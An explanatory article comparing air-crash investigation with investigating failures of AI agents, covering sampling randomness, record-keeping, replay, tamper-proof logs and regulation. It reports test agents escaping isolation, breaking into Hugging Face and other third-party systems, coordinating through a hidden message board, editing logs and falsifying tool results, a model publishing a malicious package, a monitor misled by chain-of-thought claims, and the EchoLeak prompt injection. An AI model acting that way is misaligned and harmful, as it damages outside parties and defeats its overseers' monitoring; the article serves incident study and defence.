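# Investigating AI failures that may not happen again: records, replay, interviews, causes and corrections

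## How crash investigators find causes, and what differs when an AI model fails

An incident investigation tries to find out what went wrong, why, and what to change so that it doesn't happen again. Airlines, regulators and aircraft makers have relied on such investigations for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence now conduct them too, because large language models (the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude) increasingly work as agents. Agents carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and can do damage in the process.

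Investigators of air crashes and AI failures use much the same method. They start from records, form explanations, test them and recommend corrections. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model in the same situation may not fail again. The causes of its behaviour also lie in billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can simply read. Knowing what crash investigators achieve, which is less tidy than their reputation suggests, helps us judge how serious these difficulties are.

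### The rules for air accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted common rules for accident inquiries in 1951. The current edition is ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), an annex to the treaty on international civil aviation. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability, which courts may do in separate proceedings. One reason for the separation is that witnesses may stop talking if they expect their statements to be used in a prosecution. Investigators therefore withhold statements, medical details and cockpit recordings unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the harm to future inquiries.

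The country where the crash happened normally runs the investigation, through a body independent of its aviation regulator. That country must also protect the evidence from damage, theft and decay. An investigator-in-charge gets unhampered access to the wreckage and the recorders. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. Representatives can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer, who know the aircraft best but do not control the investigation.

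IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) summarizes the investigation timetable for airline pilots. A preliminary report is due within 30 days for accidents that draw heightened public attention, and a public final report is due within twelve months if possible. The final report separates factual information from analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations, so a reader can accept the facts and dispute the reasoning. Investigators can recommend preventive measures at any stage, and a state that receives a recommendation has 90 days to reply with what it has done, what it is considering, or why it will do nothing. If significant new evidence turns up later, the investigating state must reopen the case.

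ICAO lists six things that an investigation normally includes, one of which is determining the causes "if possible". It also distinguishes causes, which led to the accident, from contributing factors, whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. The definition of contributing factors is about probability, and it suits AI failures well. In work on AI failures, a *root cause* is an underlying condition whose removal would prevent the failure or make it much rarer.

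In aviation, an "accident" is an event that involves death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft, and a less serious event is an incident. With AI systems, *incident* usually covers both, and means an event in which the system's behaviour caused harm or came close to it.

### Recorders, wreckage and tests

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and heading at fixed intervals, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds. Investigators also use witness statements, radar tracks, maintenance records and the wreckage. Analysts of voluntary safety reports may call the person who filed a report to ask for missing details.

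Investigators can use wreckage to settle questions that no recorder covers. USAir flight 427, a Boeing 737, crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994. In the debris, investigators found the locking actuators of the right engine's thrust reverser extended, as if the reverser had opened in flight, which could have thrown the aircraft out of control. They x-rayed the actuators, took them apart and found that the pistons inside had been stowed and locked at impact, which ruled out that explanation. Metallurgists also examined the broken rudder cables and concluded that they had snapped under overload, with no sign of an earlier failure. Both results appear in the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) final report on the crash, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999).

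Here an expert interpreted the marks on a piece of metal, which is how people often picture crash investigation. The rest of the investigation went very differently.

### The Boeing 737 rudder

On March 3, 1991, United Airlines flight 585 was turning towards the runway at Colorado Springs when it yawed and rolled to the right, pitched down and hit the ground about ten seconds later. All 25 people aboard died. The flight data recorder had directly recorded only five kinds of measurement, and fire damage prevented a full test of the hydraulic unit that moves the rudder. In December 1992 the National Transportation Safety Board announced that it "could not identify conclusive evidence to explain the loss". The remaining possible causes were a fault in the flight controls and a rotor, a rolling mass of air that high winds can form near mountains.

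On September 8, 1994, USAir 427 was approaching Pittsburgh in clear weather when it met the turbulent wake of the airliner ahead, swung left and dived into a hillside, killing all 132 people aboard. This time the voice recording was excellent and the data recorder had stored 13 measurements, but not the rudder's position, because federal rules did not require it. So investigators could not tell from the data whether the rudder had moved, let alone whether a pilot or a mechanical fault had moved it.

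The investigators tried to work out the rudder's position from the aircraft's heading, but the recorder had stored the heading only once a second, and different ways of joining those points gave different rudder movements. The Board's engineers then assumed a set of control positions, simulated the flight, and compared the result with the recorded altitude, speed and heading. They changed the assumptions and ran the simulation again until the match was good. A good match showed that an explanation was possible, but the wind and the wake were uncertain, so other explanations were possible too.

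Investigators turned to the rudder's power control unit, and in particular to its servo valve, which directs hydraulic fluid to push the rudder left or right. In the 737 this valve has two cylindrical slides, one inside the other, in a close-fitting housing. The smallest gap they measured between the outer slide and the housing in the USAir valve was 0.00013 inch, about three thousandths of a millimetre. The valve had survived the crash. After a bent rod and some damaged linkage were replaced, the unit passed the manufacturer's acceptance test several times.

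Investigators then tried to make the unit fail. It kept working when they let fine particles settle in it, put gas into the hydraulic fluid, and applied sudden loads like those a wake might produce. In separate tests, they pushed small chips of various materials into a valve's openings. Nearly all of the chips sheared off, and the one type that jammed the valve, hardened steel, left a visible mark on the slide. The NTSB described the programme as an "extremely long series of tests", with hardware from dozens of aircraft.

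In January 1996 the Board set up an outside panel of specialists to suggest what else to try. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Probable Cause*, one member, a valve designer named Vick, remembered a test from 30 years earlier in which a prototype valve had stuck for a few seconds when hot fluid met cold metal. In his hotel room, he sketched out a similar test.

Meanwhile, a third aircraft provided better evidence. On June 9, 1996, Eastwind Airlines flight 517 yawed and rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia. The captain pressed hard on the left rudder pedal, which felt stiffer than normal, and eventually regained control. None of the 53 people aboard was hurt. Investigators could now interview the pilots and test an undamaged rudder unit. But they had no cockpit audio of the event, because the voice recorder stored only about 30 minutes of sound and had kept running afterward and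 recorded over it.

The thermal tests took place in August and October 1996. Technicians cooled the USAir unit to about −40°F (−40°C) and injected hydraulic fluid at 170°F (77°C). In the first run, the unit responded correctly to three commands, then stuck for about five seconds at the end of the fourth. It malfunctioned again when they repeated the test. A newly made unit worked normally under the same conditions. When the technicians dismantled the USAir valve, they found no damage and no marks from the jamming, and the unit passed its acceptance test again.

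Boeing's engineers found in the data that the rudder mechanism had run backwards, which nobody watching had seen. They noticed odd fluid flow during the jams and investigated it on a new unit that they had modified to simulate a jam. When the outer slide was stuck far enough from neutral, a hard push on the pedal bent the internal linkage slightly and let the inner slide travel past its intended stop. Fluid then went to the wrong side, the rudder moved opposite to the pilot's command, and pressing harder on the correct pedal could not stop it.

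The Board next compared three units by jamming each outer slide with a tool. In one direction, the new unit stalled or reversed when the jam was at least 38 percent of full travel from neutral. The threshold was 17 percent for the Eastwind unit and 12 percent for the USAir unit, so the units from the two troubled aircraft could stall or reverse with the slide jammed closer to neutral.

Even so, this did not prove what had happened in the air. Normal flight would not be expected to produce the temperature difference that jammed the valve, and later flight measurements showed the fluid and valve at similar temperatures. The Board adopted its final report in March 1999, eight years after the Colorado Springs crash. In its numbered findings, reposted online as NTSB (2022), it concluded that all three upsets were "most likely" rudder reversals. It also found that tight clearances, heat, particles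 in the fluid "or other unknown factors" could cause a jam and leave no obvious physical evidence. The parties to the investigation interpreted the evidence differently, according to AVweb's *USAir 427*. The pilots' union held that the valve had jammed and that some such jams leave no marks.

Corrections began before investigators were certain of the cause. By early 1997 the Board had sent the US regulator about twenty recommendations, and Boeing redesigned the valve. The Board found that the redesign should prevent this kind of reversal, but that other faults in the rudder system could still cause a loss of control. It also complained that the regulator's slowness in requiring better data recorders had "significantly hampered investigators".

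A physical part that people could test saved the inquiry. The valve that engineers tested in 1996 was the same one that had flown in 1994, with the same clearances. They could heat it, jam it, measure it, and compare it with others. They could also trace the fault from the slide through the linkage, port and fluid to the rudder. The jam was brief and left no trace, but once someone had triggered it, engineers could see how it happened.

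### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The random draw is called *sampling*.

The usual conversion from scores to probabilities is the softmax function. If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

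$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1. *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that the operator chooses. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, so that the favourite nearly always wins. A high temperature flattens them.

Suppose an agent has failed to log in to a server and has written "Access denied, so I will". Suppose too that only three tokens can follow: "report" with a score of 2, "retry" with 1 and "bypass" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "bypass" has a probability of 1/11.11, or 9 percent.

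| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| retry | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| bypass | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

All three columns use the same model. At temperature 1, it writes "bypass" about once in eleven tries. An investigator who has the record of a try that produced the word and repeats it ten times has a 39 percent chance of never seeing the word again (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39).

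Real runs contain thousands of draws, and each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so small differences grow. If every token in a passage of 100 had a probability of 90 percent, the whole passage would come out word for word about once in 38,000 attempts. The behaviour can be more common than that, because an agent can arrive at the same act through many different wordings. But a second run won't replay the first unless the operator recorded the *seed*, the number from which the random generator starts, and uses it again. Even then, tiny differences in computer arithmetic can change which token is chosen when the choice is close.

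An agent is the same process with tools attached. Some of the text the model writes is a command, for example to open a web page. Software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Many models also write out reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The *transcript* is the full record of a run, with its instructions, reasoning, messages, commands and results. If someone has kept it, it serves the same purpose for an investigator as both flight recorders.

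### Where the scores come from

The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a particular version of the model. A large model has many billions of weights. The computer turns the tokens into lists of numbers, combines these with the weights through multiplication and addition in a series of layers, and produces one score for each possible token.

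The model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A program runs the model on a passage of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have raised that probability. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages include *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards behaviour that scores well.

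Nobody writes a rule such as "stop if the target belongs to a real company" at any point in this process. In ordinary software, a programmer might have written that line, and an investigator could check whether it was there. A trained model may well tend to stop in such a situation, but the tendency comes from the combined effect of a great many weights, which also contribute to the model's grammar, arithmetic and politeness. Anyone who opens the file of weights sees a very long list of decimals. Developers do write instructions for their models and descriptions of how they want them to behave, and an investigator can read those. However, researchers can only partly determine whether and how such a text shaped a particular act, using *interpretability* methods, which try to read what a model's internal activity represents.

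Someone chose certain dimensions of the 737's rudder valve for a reason and wrote it down, but no such document exists for a weight in an AI model. Parker, the company that made the valve, still had an engineering order from March 1966 that changed those dimensions to "insure accumulated tolerances will not cause reverse flow". Parker told the NTSB that the phrase referred to leakage and had nothing to do with a rudder moving the wrong way. Even if that explanation is wrong, the order records a reason for the change.

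Investigators of an AI failure have one advantage over crash investigators: a developer that has kept the right version of the model can copy its weights perfectly and run them as often as the budget allows. The investigators of the United 585 crash had only one rudder unit to examine, and fire had ruined it.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model never intended for release, could find and exploit security flaws. The research model drove most of what followed. The tests ran in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. From July 8, agents got past the isolation and reached the public internet, where they looked for material that would help them solve their test tasks. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a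 company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took four private code repositories. Agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, informed Hugging Face the next day and went public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that a monitoring alert on June 27 had led staff to agents that were misusing an internal service, and that the staff on call had decided the test could continue.

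Anthropic disclosed four incidents, covering seven runs, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. All four happened during security exercises that one outside partner had built. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems in January, after it had tried and failed to abort its task.
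- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated third-party accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.

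Anthropic made three of these public on July 30 and found the fourth in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In both cases the developer investigated its own product first, then brought in outside evaluators, including METR, by agreement. Annex 13 would have put an independent authority in charge from the start.

### Two separate obstacles

When an AI model fails, the failure may not recur, and investigators may be unable to inspect its cause. These difficulties can occur separately and call for different remedies, though people tend to treat them as one problem, "AI is unpredictable".

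The transcript of the research model that stopped contains a readable account of its decision. The model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they were a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake, and broke off the attack at once. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in that transcript to see what else it might have done, a method known as *resampling*. On most of the new runs it kept attacking, so the original stop was lucky. An investigator with only the transcript would have credited the model with a caution that it usually lacked.

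Claude Mythos 5 presents the opposite difficulty. Anthropic built a simulated exercise resembling the one in which the model had gone wrong, and the model took severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Although a simulation is not the original event, a rate this high means the behaviour is unlikely to have been a fluke. Anthropic was mainly concerned about what it called biased reasoning, in which the model kept interpreting signs of the real internet in whatever way allowed it to carry on. Anthropic searched its training data and its production models back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of this habit, but found no definitive root cause.

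The 737 investigators spent years trying to reproduce a jam. Once they did, they could explain it within weeks, because engineers could trace it through the metal parts. The Mythos 5 failure was easy to reproduce but hard to explain.

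## Securing the records of a failed run

Records of an AI agent's run can disappear through routine operations, as the cockpit audio from Eastwind flight 517 did. They may be deleted on a scheduled date or lost when a crashed machine restarts from an older copy. A new run won't reproduce a lost transcript, so investigators depend on what the operator chose to store before anyone knew the run would fail.

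### What to keep, and why

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a detailed list of what to store. It draws on accident research in aviation and similar fields, which traces causes from an individual's mistake back to the organisation that set up the conditions for it. It sorts the possible causes of AI agent incidents into three groups.

- *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to the model's input, often out of the user's sight) and the scaffolding (the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its commands).
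- *Contextual factors* belong to the occasion. They include the task, the tools and whatever information the agent came across.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in what the agent did with all this. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a sound choice wrongly. The term does not imply that the model thinks as people do.

Cognitive errors come just before the harm, and system and contextual factors help to produce them. Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant would pass on confidential data without the user doing anything. The hostile email was a contextual factor, and the filters that let it through were a system factor. The cognitive error is less clear, because the model may have mistaken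 the attacker's instructions for the user's, or it may have recognised them as hostile and obeyed anyway. These faults would call for different corrections, and the public advisories do not show which one occurred. To find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the model's reasoning, and the history of changes to the filters.

Each record in the table below helps to answer a question that comes up later in an investigation.

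| Record | Question it helps to answer | Factors it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and other hidden instructions | Did the developer's own wording invite the act? | System |
| The user's request, and the pages and files the agent read | Was the task unclear, or had someone planted instructions? | Contextual |
| Scaffolding logs | Did the software drop or alter something on its way to or from the model? | System |
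| Chain of thought | What reasons did the model write down before it acted? | All three |
| Tool calls and results, with times | What did the agent do, and what could it have known at that moment? | All three |
| Model version, sampling settings and seed | Can anyone rerun the same model under the same conditions? | All three |
| Change logs and training documents | Did the behaviour start with an update? | System |
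| Memory and context summaries | Which earlier events could the model still see? | Contextual, cognitive |
| State of outside systems | What did the agent change, and would a rerun meet the same conditions? | Contextual |

The chain of thought is relevant to all three groups, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what caused its behaviour. Reusing the same seed also doesn't guarantee an identical rerun by itself.

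The full wording of the instructions can matter a great deal. Anthropic examined the prompts from its four incidents and found that none stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could look for its target. A summary such as "we told the model to attack a fictional company" would have hidden that omission.

Memory and context summaries deserve their own entry among the records to secure, although Ezell and colleagues do not list them separately. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run exceeds that limit, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model continues from there. In one of the 2026 cases, Claude Mythos 5's run took 1,881 actions, with compactions at about actions 870 and 1,690. Anthropic later paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect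 real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged a possible effect fell to almost zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40 percent after the second. An investigator who had the complete history but not those two summaries would be reading text that the model could no longer see.

Outside systems are the hardest to preserve because they belong to other people and keep changing. For example, the public repository removed Mythos 5's malicious package within an hour. A transcript shows only what the agent asked to see, so Ezell and colleagues recommend recording a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart. They add that the user holds some of this information, such as browser settings or account permissions.

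### What investigators had in the OpenAI case

OpenAI's July 2026 incident shows how far real records fall short of such a list. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the evidence. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

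OpenAI meant to keep its test agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had the contents of this message board, about 1.2 million entries, and pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought.

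The investigators assembled that collection over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. During the second visit, they tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could at first find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the board and supplied 1,196, some of which the investigators already had.

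A new sample of 100 messages gave a much better result. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of them, and probably the right agent for six more. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's traffic, but contained only a little over 90 percent of the activity, because most of the transcripts were incomplete. Other investigators should copy this test, which checks one set of records against a separately collected set. Here it showed that the first 285 transcripts left out most of what happened.

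Resets had erased some of the missing material. Each agent ran its commands in a container, an isolated software environment. When a container reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and lost both the latest part of its transcript and its memory of that part. The investigators estimated that resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity. One agent found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Other transcripts stopped early. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified some tool results, apparently as small tests.

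The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them in the time available. So the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see a clock, for instance by asking its computer for the date. They estimated the times in between by assuming that every step took equally long. If an agent saw the time $t_a$ at step *a* and $t_b$ at step *b*, the estimated time of a step *k* between them is

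$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

An agent that saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240 would have reached step 220 at about 14:05. To test this method, the investigators hid known clock readings and estimated them from neighbouring ones, making about 139,000 estimates. Half were within about 12 seconds of the truth, and 99.8 percent were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Clock readings tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without one. Even an error of a few minutes can matter in this case, because hundreds of agents were reacting to one another's messages and the error could reverse who appeared to have informed whom. The operator could have avoided the problem by storing the time with each action, which takes only a few bytes.

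### Reading more than people can read

Wijk and colleagues report that transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. If the average was five million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens, or almost five billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to finish. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

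These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. More subtly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one episode, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first had made the act sound too serious, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the act.

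The investigators also relied on a model with a conflict of interest. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, so it was reporting on the misconduct of its own copies. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a more independent second reader, although OpenAI would have had to let it see confidential transcripts. People can also read a random sample themselves, as the investigators did with some passages. They judged that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

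Anthropic began reviewing its runs for incidents on July 23 and identified three the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had examined 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many runs and little time, it relied on AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These transcripts included the fourth incident.

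After finding it in August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

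Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but four is a small test. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The reasoning in a transcript could also mislead Claude in its part of the review. Anthropic measured this risk by running one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half. Anyone searching old transcripts should have the actions judged both on their own and together with the reasoning.

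If the operator had tested every run's internet access and stored the result, it could have found the exposed runs with a database query. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have examined transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also said that it had generally run automated reviews after evaluations had finished, on only a sample of transcripts. It now asks outside testers to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity while the test is running.

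### Protecting records from changes

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has changed the records since the event, whether that is an intruder, an employee or the agent under investigation. The usual safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new record together with the previous fingerprint:

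$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the *i*-th record, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar joins the two pieces together. Anyone who alters record 50 changes fingerprint 50 and every later one. The operator could still rewrite the whole chain or cut off its end, so it should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. That party learns nothing about the content but can later confirm that the chain is the original.

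A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, so the operator needs a second record from another source to compare it with. Accident investigators similarly compare flight recorder data with radar tracks. A transcript might show that an agent opened one web page, while a network log kept outside the agent's container shows connections to ten.

Where the log is stored also matters. In the OpenAI case, agents often edited the log files they could reach inside their own containers. Those edits did not affect the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received, because OpenAI recorded the transcripts by a different mechanism. The message board was less secure. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but has said that agents had gained administrator rights on its host computers by July 19. The investigators found no successful edits or deletions, but could not rule them out.

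### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers both logging and incident reports. Its logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. These rules are not yet in force. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026 and extended the deadlines. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems that serve as safety components in regulated products.

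| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers (19) and organisations that use the systems (26) | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | The same dates |
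| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, the same dates |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most capable models | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and keep incident documentation for five years | Published July 2025; underlying duty since August 2025 |
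| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |

Article 73 of the Act contains the closest equivalent to aviation's rule on protecting wreckage. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article is in a different chapter from the logging rules, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the definition of that category applies.

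Even when the logging articles take effect, providers will still decide much of what to log. Article 12 describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. It gives a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and it doesn't mention chains of thought, seeds or context summaries. Many agents, including most of those that write software, will also fall outside the high-risk category. The Act also largely exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and the runs in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases were tests.

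The rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to such cases. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary code of practice, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and calls for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. Before the amendment was published, ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office would still gain its full enforcement role on August 2, 2026. Ezell and colleagues reviewed the code's third draft in 2025 and noted that the EU had not explained how to carry out a root-cause analysis or which information to base it on. The five-year retention rule covers what a company gathers about an incident, but doesn't require the company to have kept the transcripts in the first place.

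SB 53 does not require that either. A company's report to California's Office of Emergency Services must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody could easily meet neither condition.

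Taken together, these laws set deadlines for explaining an incident but seldom require the records that an explanation needs.

### Privacy and promises to delete

An agent's log can also contain other people's private information, such as emails that an office assistant opened or passwords that a user gave a browsing agent. If the agent broke into a system, the log may contain the data it stole. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, so anyone who keeps the complete transcripts may also be keeping some of that data.

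Many developers have promised to delete such material. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. European data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires, and gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions.

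Promises to delete user data have already conflicted with the need to preserve evidence. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and stored the data separately under restricted access until the obligation ended that September.

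Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that the developer extends when an incident needs investigation, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money. This limits how much personal data is stored, but works only if someone notices the incident before the records are deleted. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence, and the AI Act's six-month minimum would probably have been too short as well. For agents that can act on outside systems, a year seems a more sensible minimum, at least for the list of actions and network connections.

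Longer retention is easier to defend if the records are sealed. The operator can encrypt each run with its own key, store the keys separately from the data, require two people to approve any opening, and log every access. It can then delete a run by destroying its key. If the hash chain covers the encrypted records, an outsider can still verify the chain after the content is unreadable. This removes much of the conflict between tamper-resistant logs and the right to erasure.

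Investigators can also read the records where they are kept instead of receiving copies. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the incident report and showing investigators the complete ones on request. METR and Redwood worked this way at OpenAI. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Anthropic published one transcript, from the Mythos 5 run, and initially withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. Such arrangements protect third parties, but everyone else has to trust the few people who saw the unpublished records.

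None of this helps when a developer has agreed to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose strict conditions for customers who want such agreements. The sealed log could also be kept by the customer, who already has the data.

### A minimum record for one run

The estimates below are for a long run of 10 million tokens and 5,000 actions. A token of English text is about four characters, or four bytes. The sizes of the uncut tool output, the network log and the saved files are guesses and will vary widely with the task.

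| Item | What to store | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Every instruction (including hidden ones), reasoning passage, message and tool result, once each | 40 MB |
| Tokens | The exact tokens the model received and produced, with the probability of each | 80 MB |
| Actions | Start and end time, tool, tool version and any error | 5 MB |
| Context | Every summary and memory file, and a list of what the model could see at each step | 5 MB |
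| Settings | Model and software versions, hardware, temperature, seed, permissions, and internet access as tested | Under 1 MB |
| Uncut tool output | Results that the software shortened before the model saw them | 100 MB |
| Network log | Every outside connection, recorded from outside the container | 20 MB |
| Hash chain | One fingerprint per action, with the latest sent regularly to an outside party | Under 1 MB |
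| **Total without saved files** | | **About 250 MB** |
| Outside state | Files that changed, saved at the start, before any reset and at the end, and copies of the web pages used | 1 to 10 GB |

The tokens need their own entry because software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way, and a rerun should start from the same split. The list of what the model could see saves space because a simple log would store the model's entire input again at every step. For a run of 5,000 steps with an average input of 100,000 tokens, that would take about 2 GB, fifty times as much as storing each piece of text once.

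Records of all 1,300 runs in the OpenAI investigation, at 250 MB each, would take up about 325 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Saved files of 5 GB per run would add 6.5 terabytes, a small amount for a company that trains large models. The operator also needs to keep one copy of the weights for each model version, which takes about 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. Investigators without access to the weights can read the records but cannot rerun the model, as was the case with the main model in the OpenAI investigation.

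## Replaying a recorded run exactly

An investigator who has the weights and a complete record can attempt an *exact replay*, which means running the same model on the same inputs so that every token matches the original. Sending the same request again will almost never produce the same text. If each token had a 90 percent chance of matching, a 200-token answer would match word for word about 7 times in 10 billion attempts, and an agent's run may contain millions of tokens. The investigator therefore has to control everything the text depended on, starting with the random draws.

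### Repeating the random draws

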